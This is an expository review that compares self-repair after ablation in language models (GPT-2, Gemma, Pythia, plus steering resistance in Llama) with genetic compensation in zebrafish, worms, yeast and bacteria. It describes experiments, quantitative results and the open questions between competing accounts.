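Take neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. On true statements its own term is −0.33 and its γ is −0.73:

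- At λ = 1, *E* = −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06.
- At λ = 0, *E* = −0.33.
- At λ = −1, *E* = −0.33 + 0.73 = +0.40.

In the intact model, the neuron reduces support for the correct verdict. It offsets the core's signal in proportion to that signal's strength, so it offsets less when damage weakens the signal. Neither of its two coefficients changes, but if an experimenter compared only the intact model with the neutral dose, the neuron's contribution would seem to improve by 0.73 logits in response to the damage.

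Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core could influence, all of which promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. In 68 of them, γ differed reliably from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The weights alone roughly predicted the strength of the coupling, but not its sign. When a component's input weights were better aligned with the core's output, its γ tended to be larger in magnitude, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

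They then tested the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover with a γ of −0.89. The next strongest was a backup head with a γ of −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third was the other negative name mover, whose response curved because it depended on the core mainly through head 7. When the team controlled head 7 as well, that response also became nearly straight.

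### Why the shape of the response matters

A recruited component might start working only when the signal falls below some level, so a plot of its contribution against the dose would be flat and then rise. A coefficient already present in the intact network gives a constant slope, starting from the smallest disturbance. A straight line therefore suggests that the network performs the same computation before and after an ablation, only with different inputs.

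Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, which rules out a large, sharp switch shared by all the prompts. The response may not be exactly linear, since a slightly curved line predicted the new points better and the response levelled off beyond λ = −1. The measurements were averages over about 500 pairs of statements. If each pair had a threshold at a different dose, the average could still rise smoothly, just as a population of flies with different thresholds responds gradually to increasing heat. Testing this would require dose curves for individual prompts.

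Gong and colleagues' own data also point to a gradual response. When they reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, almost the same amount at each step. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the same circuit in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. As they gradually moved a head's activation from its normal value to its value on a different prompt, the part of its effect that depended on the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

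A straight line does not exclude a dormant backup, however. In the example that Gong and colleagues use to define perfect dormancy, the output is proportional to

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

where *q* is 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are gone, and *b* is the backup's activation. The backup's share is (1 − *q*)*b*, which is zero in the intact model. If *q* could take intermediate values, that share would grow in a straight line as *q* fell. In the terms of the dose law, a dormant backup is simply a counterweight whose own term equals −γ, so that the two cancel at λ = 1. The slope shows how a component responds to damage, and its value at λ = 1 shows whether it was active beforehand.

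The real backup heads together contributed +0.57 to the intact margin, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them as a group. Ahmad and colleagues' account of compensation as a brake being released does not fit them well either, because they already supported Mary. For example, a head with an own term of 0.15 and a γ of −0.08 contributes 0.07 in the intact model and 0.15 at the neutral dose. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, although it helps throughout and helps more when the core is weak. Their account applies much better to head 7 and to the Gemma neuron.

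The two studies disagree about at least one head, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its γ from zero. The methods may explain the difference. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured only what the head wrote directly to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two name movers and measured the head's total effect.

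### Release and backup in the same network

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both processes together. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the result as follows:

harm = deficit − release − backup − rescaling

The deficit is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. The harm is how far the margin still falls after the rest of the network responds. Release is how much less the suppressing heads subtract, and backup is the net change in the contribution of all other heads and MLP layers.

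In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating the ten strongest heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Backup supplied 0.51 and release 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling. With twenty or more heads ablated, backup was at least twice as large as release. Release can restore only what the suppressing heads had been subtracting, 0.41 logits in this model, so it reaches a limit as the damage grows.

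Both accounts can therefore be true of the same network. The measurements do not show what happens inside the backup term, which includes both components that add more and erasure neurons that subtract less. The dose law may describe many of those components too. The 2026 results best support the reading that networks respond to ablations gradually, through couplings that existed before the ablation, some of which weaken an opposing contribution while others strengthen a supporting one.

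Compensation also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model was still 0.38 logits short. The small model's suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had much more suppression to release.

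The large model's other heads still responded. With a deficit of about 0.85 logits, its margin fell by 0.58, and preventing the most helpful heads from adjusting increased the fall to 0.88. Yet the net response of all remaining heads was only 0.07, possibly because harmful changes elsewhere partly cancelled the helpful ones. The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, but all these results come from one kind of sentence and from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They are a reason not to assume that a large model will tolerate an edit as well as a small one, but they do not support a forecast for any particular model size.

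### What an ablation says about importance

A small loss after an ablation can mean that a component does little or that the rest of the network makes up for it. In GPT-2 small, removing only the name movers causes a loss of 0.28 logits, even though those heads directly supply 2.52. Removing only the backups would also cause a small loss. Both tests correctly measure how the removal affects the output, but not how much the heads contribute in the intact model.

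*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves for a simplified network that redundancy can produce a similar discrepancy even if nothing responds to the damage. Suppose two components each contribute +4 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the sign of their sum determines the answer. The totals are +8 and −2. Copying one component's value from A into B gives 4 − 1 = +3 and reverses the answer, which makes that component look decisive. Deleting it leaves +4 on A and −1 on B, so neither answer changes and the component looks dispensable. The other component's output never changes. To show self-repair rather than redundancy, an experiment has to measure a change in the surviving components, as Gong and colleagues did.

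The replacement value also matters. For the earlier core neuron, with values of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite verdict. If its values on the two statements were 6 and 5, zero would be a dose of −11. Setting the neuron to zero on every prompt therefore gives each prompt a different dose, often in the region where the dose law no longer holds. Using the average value centres the doses better, but they still vary. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for the two name movers, replacing the output with its average gave a median dose of almost exactly zero for both, but for one of them, 40% of the sentence pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1.

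Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the direction of a test can change its result. A researcher can put a head's disrupted activation into an otherwise normal run, or its normal activation into an otherwise disrupted run. The two tests give the same result only if the head's effect does not depend on the rest of the model. On the name-moving task in GPT-2 medium, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.15. The team also found that disrupting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the margin less than disrupting only the 26 in the circuit, which a list of single-head scores could not have predicted.

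Ablation remains useful for finding components whose loss matters, since repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their effects would seldom hide them. A finding of no effect needs more support, which an experimenter can seek by removing suspected substitutes together, holding later components at their original outputs, or trying several doses. For a developer who wants to delete a dangerous behaviour, though, the total effect on the output is the right measure, because the deployed model will include any compensation by the network.

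### Why self-repair is not learning

Because the weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, nothing about the damage could carry over from one prompt to the next. Repeating a prompt with the same ablation would produce the same compensation each time.

Earlier training created the couplings, but not necessarily for repair. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models build up too much support for an answer in their middle layers and then suppress the excess. If so, repair is a side effect of the suppression depending on the excess. In four Pythia models, the two broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in their models before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so instruction tuning did not produce them.

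Rushing and Nanda consider whether self-repair is instead a by-product of each layer correcting whatever error remains in the stream's draft of the answer. A later head would then do a job that an earlier one had left undone. In support of this, backup heads started moving names when they received the input that name movers normally get, but heads that continue repeated patterns did not seem to be repaired in this way. Only McGrath and colleagues suggest that robustness itself is useful. They speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training and so favours networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test the idea.

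Self-repair could even weaken the pressure on a network to rebuild what an edit removed, because it leaves less loss for training to reduce. If Mary and John were the only possible answers, the loss would be ln(1 + e^−margin), which is 0.074 for the intact margin of 2.57, 0.096 without the name movers, and 0.248 without the name movers or their backups. Restoring the original margin would therefore lower the loss by about 0.02 in the network that still has its backups and by about 0.17, nearly eight times as much, in the network without them.

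## Responses triggered by the damage: transcriptional adaptation

A network with fixed weights can respond to an ablation only by running the same computation on different inputs. A cell can also change how much of each protein it makes. After some mutations, it makes more of a protein related to the missing one, a response biologists call transcriptional adaptation. The trigger is often the broken gene's messenger RNA, not the absence of its protein.

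### The healthy *egfl7* mutants

The zebrafish gene *egfl7* provided the first clear case. Earlier knockdowns with morpholinos, reagents that can stop the cell from translating an RNA, had caused severe blood vessel defects in embryos. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) instead deleted four bases of the gene. Cells read RNA in threes, so the deletion shifts every later triplet, and the mutant protein ends early after 29 wrong amino acids. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had a brain haemorrhage. The others had no obvious defects, and mutants grew into fertile adults.

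To check whether the morpholino was simply toxic, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the offspring of parents that each had one broken copy of the gene. About a quarter of such embryos have two broken copies, half have one and a quarter have none. If the morpholino did its harm somewhere other than *egfl7*, the 32 embryos that developed vessel defects should have split into about 8, 16 and 8, but they split into 3, 12 and 17. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 affected embryos had two broken copies. Most of the harm therefore came from blocking *egfl7*. If the mutants had been healthy because their shortened protein still worked, the morpholino would have harmed them too, so that explanation is also unlikely.

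The team next compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares a functional region with the Egfl7 protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. RNA levels of two other emilin genes were also higher. None of the three increased after morpholino treatment or after CRISPR interference, in which a disabled DNA-cutting enzyme sits on the targeted gene and obstructs its copying into RNA. When Rossi and colleagues injected emilin RNA together with the morpholino, a significant proportion of the embryos did not develop the circulation defects, so emilins can at least partly replace Egfl7.

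Diofano, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*, tested whether mutants depend on the substitute, using the muscle gene *bag3*. Only about 21% of zebrafish embryos responded normally to touch after *bag3* was knocked down, compared with 95% of *bag3* mutants. The mutants made extra Bag2, a related protein. Knocking down *bag2* gave the mutants severe heart and muscle defects but did no such harm to embryos with a working *bag3*. This is good evidence that Bag2 was compensating, at least in embryos, but from nine months of age the mutants died at a higher rate than normal fish.

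Many other mismatches between mutants and knockdowns probably come from problems with the knockdown or the mutation, not from compensation. *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021) describes a project in which Kok and colleagues made more than twenty zebrafish mutants, mostly in genes thought to matter for blood vessels. Ten lacked the defects that knockdowns had led researchers to expect, and Kok and colleagues concluded that off-target effects of morpholinos, the molecules used for knockdowns, were more common than assumed. Sometimes the mutation itself fails to disable the gene. One bacterial gene stayed toxic after a frameshift, apparently because the cell could start reading it at a second start signal further along.

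### From a faulty RNA to a more active relative

A deletion like the one in *egfl7* usually creates a premature stop codon, a triplet that ends the protein too soon. Cells destroy many RNAs that contain such a codon, through a process called nonsense-mediated decay. In the *egfl7* mutants, the gene's RNA fell to about half its normal level.

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) examined mutations in six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. In every case, at least one related gene became more active. They also measured newly copied, unprocessed RNA for four of these related genes, and it had increased for all four. The cells were therefore copying these genes more often, not just keeping the finished RNA for longer.

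Several experiments pointed to RNA breakdown as the trigger:

- Two mutations produced a premature stop codon but little or no loss of RNA, and the related genes did not respond.
- Disabling *upf1*, a central gene in the decay system, preserved more of the mutant RNA in three zebrafish mutants and abolished the response.
- Healthy embryos increased the expression of a related gene when the team injected RNA without its protective cap, which cells quickly degrade. The same RNA had no effect when it carried a sequence that blocks degradation.

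The RNA's sequence influences which genes respond. In three kinds of mutant mouse cell, at least 50% of the genes with a sequence similar to the mutant RNA became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. Pieces of RNA from the zebrafish gene *hif1ab* activated its relative *epas1a* only if they contained sequence that the two genes share. This match doesn't depend on the function of the lost protein. But genes with similar sequences often make proteins with similar functions, which is presumably why the response often helps.

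RNA breaks down outside the nucleus, but the genes that respond are inside it, so something has to carry the signal back. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues reported one link in 2026 in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*. They switched off genes across the genome, one at a time, and found that the response needs the RNA-binding protein ILF3. When they artificially brought ILF3 to a gene's RNA, that gene's expression increased. According to MIT News, the degraded RNA leaves small fragments with a sequence that works like an address. The Whitehead Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports that mutations in this sequence weakened the response, so general stress is an unlikely explanation.

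Researchers still disagree about whether the RNA has to break down to trigger the response. Sztal and Stainier, in *Transcriptional adaptation* (2020), review a rival 2019 zebrafish study in which a premature stop codon seemed to be enough. In that study's model, the protein Upf3a binds the faulty RNA and helps bring enzymes to related genes, where they alter the packaging of the DNA so that the cell copies the genes into RNA more often. The rival team also injected uncapped RNA and saw no response. Sztal and Stainier suggest that little of the RNA would have been left when the team looked, at a day and a half instead of six hours.

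Later results still conflict on the role of Upf1. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response*, again found that the response required Upf3a but not Upf1, this time for the zebrafish gene *leg1*. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) cites evidence from zebrafish, worms, mouse cells and human cells that losing UPF1 at least partly blocks the response, but says the nature of the trigger is still debated. Both accounts attribute the response to the faulty RNA, so the comparison with networks does not depend on which is right.

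### Mutants that make no RNA

If faulty RNA is the trigger, a mutant that never makes the RNA should not respond, even though it lacks the protein just as completely. El-Brolosy and colleagues made such mutants by deleting either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying starts. Mutants for three zebrafish genes and three mouse genes that had passed the earlier tests no longer activated the related gene. These animals and cells were also worse off than those with premature-stop mutations. For example, fish without *hbegfa* RNA had slow blood circulation, and fish without *alcama* RNA had an elongated heart chamber. The corresponding premature-stop mutants had neither defect.

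For *egfl7*, the experiments compare as follows:

| Intervention | Faulty RNA to break down | Emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-base deletion | Yes | Increase | Nearly normal |
| Morpholino | No | No increase | Severe defects |
| CRISPR interference | No | No increase | Defects of varying severity |
| Deletion of the whole gene | No | Smaller increase | Pronounced defects |

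The results in the last row are less clear-cut than the others. The emilins still increased somewhat without any *egfl7* RNA, so something else must contribute. The *egfl7* gene also contains the sequence for a small regulatory RNA, and if the deletion removed that too, its loss may account for some of the vessel damage. Of the twelve genes similar to *Actg1* whose expression increased in the ordinary mutant mouse cells, five also increased in cells without *Actg1* RNA.

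*Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Serobyan, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to a small worm with five genes for actin, a structural protein. Most mutations in one of these genes, *act-5*, cause death, sterility or paralysis, but a mutant with a premature stop codon seems healthy. It has less *act-5* RNA than normal and more *act-3* RNA. Two deletion mutants with normal levels of *act-5* RNA showed no increase in *act-3* RNA.

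Normal worms use *act-5* mainly in the intestine and *act-3* in the pharynx, the feeding tube at the front of the body. Serobyan and colleagues attached the *act-3* promoter to a gene for a red fluorescent protein. The protein glowed only in the pharynx in normal worms, but also in the intestine in *act-5* mutants. The damage had switched on a promoter that is normally silent in the intestine, whereas a standing buffer relies on a duplicate gene that is already active in the right place.

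The two *act-5* deletions still produced RNA, so they test whether RNA breakdown matters but not what happens when there is no RNA to break down. The team tested the second case using *unc-89*, a very large muscle gene. Three mutants with premature stop codons looked healthy and had increased expression of a related gene, *sax-3*. Worms with a deletion that removed most forms of *unc-89* RNA showed no change in *sax-3* expression, grew poorly and had sterile offspring.

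The team also disabled genes that produce or transport small RNAs. The worms still degraded the faulty *act-5* RNA, but *act-3* expression no longer increased. These worms had problems such as slow growth, uncoordinated movement and death as larvae.

### When the missing protein is the trigger

Cells can also respond directly to the loss of a protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of *Rpl22*, a mouse gene for part of the ribosome, which builds proteins. The RPL22 protein normally suppresses a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Mice without *Rpl22* make more of the related protein, and their protein production is normal.

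Suppose a cell makes 10 units of the related protein when RPL22 is absent, and each unit of RPL22 reduces that amount by 0.8. A normal cell with 10 units of RPL22 then makes 2 units of the related protein. A knockdown that halves RPL22 raises this to 6, and a knockout raises it to 10. Restoring normal RPL22 levels in the knockout brings it back to 2. Under transcriptional adaptation, the related protein would instead stay at 2 after a morpholino knockdown, and restoring RPL22 in the knockout would not lower it.

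Knocking out or knocking down *HDAC-1* increases its relative HDAC-2 in several human and mouse cell types, as feedback predicts. But when El-Brolosy and colleagues injected normal RNA for four of their zebrafish genes into the corresponding mutants, it did not reduce the activity of the related genes. Mutants with one working copy of a gene often responded too, though less strongly.

This kind of feedback closely resembles the self-repair in language models, in which a later component suppresses an answer less when an earlier component stops supporting it. In both, a fixed negative link responds to a drop in the signal, whatever caused it.

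Some responses fit neither of these two types. Okada and Saga (2022), in *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1*, studied *Mesp1* and *Mesp2*, neighbouring mouse genes that help divide the embryo's body into segments. An enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts nearby genes, normally drives *Mesp2*. When they deleted the protein-coding part of *Mesp2* in cultured cells, the enhancer instead boosted *Mesp1* and *Anpep*, an unrelated gene on the other side of *Mesp2*. When they deleted the enhancer, neither gene's activity increased. The response did not depend on faulty RNA or the known protein feedback. The DNA was already folded so that the enhancer could reach *Mesp1*, and removing the enhancer's usual target was enough to redirect it.

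### Responses that do not help

An organism can be unhealthy even when a related gene becomes more active. Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, compared three deletions in the worm gene *clh-1*, which encodes a chloride channel. Normal worms had about 250 offspring each.

| Deletion | Effect on related genes | Average offspring | Response to nose touch |
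|---|---|---|---|
| *qa900*, no premature stop | None | 106 | Impaired |
| *ok658*, premature stop | *clh-4* doubled | 205 | Impaired |
| *qa901*, premature stop | *clh-2* and *clh-4* fell by more than half | 261 | Impaired |

All three mutants were about equally insensitive to touch, so neither response rescued that behaviour. The two premature-stop mutants had more offspring than the first mutant, although *clh-4* expression rose in one and fell in the other. Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues suggest that reducing a related gene's expression, like increasing it, may sometimes compensate. Alternatively, the three mutant proteins may differ in what they can still do. In either case, the response depended on which part of the gene was missing.

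Timing can also limit the benefit. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish mutants for *nid1a* that were short for their first three days and then caught up as related genes compensated, while knockdown embryos stayed short. In *epoa* mutants, a related gene protected the developing kidney only in larvae. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found a response in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons, but not at a later stage or in the brains of adult zebrafish. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* mentions the reverse, a response that appeared in older fish but not in younger ones.

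Nobody knows what share of harmful mutations triggers transcriptional adaptation. Researchers have reported it in zebrafish, worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, but mostly for genes they chose because a mutant looked surprisingly healthy. Xie and colleagues write that about 80% of zebrafish mutants made by gene editing have no obvious defects. That figure is only a loose upper limit on how often transcriptional adaptation compensates for a mutation, because spare genes, incomplete knockouts and insensitive tests can also make mutants look healthy.

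*Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) examined natural variants that shorten proteins in wild yeast, rather than starting from healthy mutants. The RNA from these variants showed signs of decay, but related genes showed no sign of a response. Yeast may lack the mechanism, or natural variants may rarely trigger it because selection has already removed many of the most damaging ones.

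### Looking for a counterpart in networks

Transcriptional adaptation depends on the form of the damage. Two mutants can lack the same protein but respond differently because only one makes faulty RNA. Even a healthy embryo that has lost no function can respond. For a network to have a counterpart, the edit would therefore need to leave some trace that triggers a change elsewhere, independently of the loss of the edited function.

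The closest candidate comes from activation steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream while a model writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking them to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept. The researchers took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They adjusted the strength of each direction until the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

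In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

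Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. McKenzie and colleagues call the behaviour endogenous steering resistance. Their measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the subject without restarting.

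Off-topic text was enough to cause a restart without interference inside the network, and steering mainly made recovery harder. To find the trigger, the team took the opening of steered answers and gave it to the same model without steering, as if the model had just written it. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matched answers with steering on. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

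Llama restarts when its context contains a poor answer, even if nobody has edited its activations, so the restart depends on the poor answer and not on the edit, as one would expect from error correction. Telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, which also fits a response to visible mistakes. The zebrafish response is nearly the reverse, because decaying RNA activates related genes even in embryos that still have the working gene, where no function has been lost.

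The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain. On-topic text helps a model stay on topic, so McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the steered model continued from different starting points. Its continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage. The team also considers whether the model uses the steering itself to identify which direction to suppress. That would be a response to the form of the interference, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation based on wording.

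Twenty-six internal features contribute to restarts. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features of similar activity did not reduce recovery. But the 26 features were also more active during off-topic writing, so they may be responding to the text, as other features do.

Steering is an imperfect stand-in for gene loss because it adds a signal without removing a component. A closer test would compare two edits that delete the same behaviour equally well, one of which also leaves a distinctive but otherwise harmless pattern in the residual stream. Error correction and ordinary self-repair should be about equally strong after both edits. If a substitute component became more active only when the pattern was present, including when an experimenter added it to an intact network, the network would have something like transcriptional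 adaptation.

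## How populations recover from a deleted gene over generations

Transcriptional adaptation happens within a single organism, which can only use the genes it already has. If a deletion still slows growth, the organism's descendants may recover through new mutations. Cells occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA, and a few of these errors offset the harm. Cells with such a mutation leave more descendants, so the mutation spreads. Biologists call this compensatory evolution.

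Suppose one cell in 100,000 acquires a mutation that lets it leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of its descendants to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Since 1.1^121 is about 100,000, the mutant's descendants make up half the population after about 121 generations, which takes yeast roughly a month in the laboratory.

Once an experimenter has completely removed a gene, mutation can't restore it the way it can restore a single altered letter of DNA, so recovery has to come from elsewhere in the genome. In this respect, a deletion resembles a projection that stays fixed while the rest of a network trains.

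### Four hundred generations of yeast

*The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (Szamecz, Boross and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on 187 yeast strains, each missing one gene and growing at least 10% more slowly than normal. The team kept four separate populations of each strain, 748 in all, and moved about 100,000 cells from each population to fresh broth every two days. The experiment ran for 104 days, or about 400 generations. Yeast can adapt to the broth even without losing a gene, so the team also evolved 22 healthy control populations.

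By the end, the controls grew 5% faster and the deletion strains 23% faster on average. In 68% of the deletion strains, at least one of the four populations had improved disproportionately compared with the controls, which was the team's criterion for compensation. Strains with worse initial defects were more likely to recover.

Some of this improvement may have had nothing to do with the missing gene. *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* describes an experiment with 20 populations of each of 37 deletion strains. The researchers put some of the evolved mutations into yeast with the gene intact, and many of the mutations helped that yeast too. Less fit strains also tended to adapt faster, so a weak strain can gain more than a healthy one without repairing its particular defect.

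Szamecz and colleagues have evidence that some of the compensation was specific to the deleted gene. When that gene encoded part of a protein complex, mutations affected another part of the same complex ten times as often as expected by chance. But the 68% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of strains that compensated for their own defect.

Populations that had lost the same gene usually recovered through different mutations. On average, two such populations shared only 5.3% of their mutated genes, though this was still more than the 0.1% shared by populations with different deletions. Duplicate genes contributed little to recovery. In the one clear case, yeast without the ribosome gene *RPL6B* gained extra copies of *RPL6A*, a near-duplicate of the lost gene.

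Some populations recovered by breaking a second gene. Yeast without *RPB9*, for example, makes more errors when copying DNA into RNA, and one population partly recovered by losing *WHI2*, a gene that helps stop cell division under stress. According to *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact*, the genes that evolution truncated were mostly ones whose loss should have made no difference, judging by the large map of yeast double mutants.

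### Yeast without *BEM1*

To form a bud, a yeast cell has to direct its growth to one point on its surface, a process called polarisation. The protein Cdc42 becomes active at that point, and another protein, Bem1, helps by holding Cdc42 close to its activator. *Evolutionary adaptation after crippling cell polarization follows reproducible trajectories* (Laan, Koschwanez and Murray, 2015) reports that only about 6 in 100,000 spores without the *BEM1* gene grew into colonies, compared with 95% of normal spores. Most of the filmed cells without the gene swelled up instead of budding, and many burst.

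The populations that Laan and colleagues then evolved grew at about a twelfth of the normal rate at first. After 1,000 generations they had passed 90% of it. All ten sequenced populations had a mutation in *BEM3*, five had one in *NRP1* and three had one in *BEM2*. Eight of the ten had inherited the same *BEM3* mutation from their founding colony, so the *BEM3* result is weaker evidence of repeatable evolution than ten independent mutations would be.

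The proteins made from *BEM3* and *BEM2* normally help switch Cdc42 off. Without them, Cdc42 stays active longer, so the cell no longer needs Bem1 to keep the activator nearby. The role of *NRP1* is less clear, though cells without it begin to polarise sooner.

Two populations acquired all three mutations, in the order *BEM3*, *NRP1*, *BEM2*. Laan and colleagues built strains with every combination and found that losing *BEM2* sped up growth only in cells that also lacked *BEM1*, *BEM3* and *NRP1*. In every other combination it slowed growth or made no difference. By the end, cells polarised efficiently, although some still started at two or more points at once. No other protein had replaced Bem1 in linking Cdc42 to its activator. Cells without the other three genes grew slightly worse with Bem1 than without it.

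El-Brolosy and Stainier list *BEM1* among the genes whose knockout mutants look healthier than knockdowns. Those mutants may have already picked up a helpful mutation while growing in the laboratory, which would explain the difference without any response by individual cells.

### Bacteria without a step in sugar metabolism

The gene *pgi* encodes the enzyme for the second step of the main pathway that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to break down glucose. Without it, the cell sends glucose through a side pathway that produces too much NADPH, a molecule that supplies electrons for building fats and other cell material. In *Genetic Basis of Growth Adaptation of Escherichia coli after Deletion of pgi* (2010), Charusanti, Conrad and colleagues evolved ten populations without this gene for 50 days.

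The mutants' growth rate rose 3.6-fold, to 0.50 per hour. Normal bacteria grew at 0.69 per hour before the experiment and 0.79 after 50 days in the same medium. The mutants therefore closed about two thirds of the gap to the original strain, but only a little over half of the gap to normal bacteria that had the same time to adapt.

Nine of the evolved strains had two to five mutations each. Several mutations probably reduced the surplus of NADPH, either by disabling an enzyme that makes it or by increasing one that uses it up. The sugar still could not take its normal route. Six strains also had mutations in *rpoS*, which controls the response to stress. The team tested five of the *rpoS* mutations alone, and each slightly slowed growth. But bacteria with one of these and a mutation in the NADPH-consuming enzyme grew 1.5 times as fast as bacteria with only the enzyme mutation. The ten populations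 ended with similar growth rates but different metabolisms. Some released both acetate and formate as waste, others only acetate, and the rest neither.

### What returns

Populations that lose a gene usually recover at least some of their lost growth, because selection acts on growth. Whether they also recover the lost function depends on whether cells can grow well without it. In *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF*, Näsvall and Abdalaal (2026) deleted a gene that *Salmonella* needs to make the amino acid tryptophan. They gave the bacteria only a little tryptophan, so once it ran out, only cells that could make their own would keep growing.

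Within 85 generations, 31 of 48 populations could grow without tryptophan. Näsvall and Abdalaal traced the recovery in 30 of them to mutations in *hisA* or *trpA*, which encode enzymes for other reactions. The altered enzymes probably carry out the missing reaction alongside their own, although the team measured growth, not the reaction itself. This second function made the *hisA* mutants grow more slowly than normal bacteria while tryptophan was still available.

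Studies differ on how much gene expression returns to normal. Szamecz and colleagues compared eight of their strains before and after evolution. The deletions had changed the expression of between 81 and 588 genes, and typically only 10–30% of these moved significantly back towards normal. McCloskey, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of gene knockout strains of E. coli reveal regulatory architectures*, found much more restoration. In their populations without *pgi*, about 80% of the RNA changes they classified were disturbances that later reversed.

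The two teams classified changes differently, so these percentages are not directly comparable. The gap may also have a biological cause. McCloskey and colleagues deleted metabolic genes, and bacteria adjust the expression of many genes according to the levels of small molecules in the cell. Once a few mutations correct those levels, expression of the affected genes can return to normal without mutations in the genes themselves.

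Normal growth can also hide a change in which genes a cell depends on. *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* (Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines yeast that lacks *BEM1*, *BEM3* and *NRP1* but grows almost as well as normal yeast. The team disrupted genes throughout the genome and found 883, over 13% of the total, whose loss mattered more or less than in normal yeast. Increases and decreases were almost equally common, and many of the genes had no clear connection to polarisation. The team compared this strain only with normal yeast, so some of the changes may come from the original loss of *BEM1* rather than from the compensation.

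Recovery often carries over only partly to new environments. Szamecz and colleagues grew 237 evolved populations in 14 environments with different nutrients and stresses. The populations did better than the same strains before evolution in 52% of cases and worse in 8%, with no clear change in the rest. Populations that had lost the same gene also differed more from one another in the new environments than in the original broth. The benefit of losing *WHI2*, for instance, disappeared when the broth contained cycloheximide, a drug that blocks protein production. *Pleiotropy drives evolutionary repair of the responsiveness of polarized cell growth* reports that deleting *BEM3* and *NRP1* has little effect on polarised growth during normal cell division but greatly reduces it after yeast runs out of glucose and changes its metabolism.

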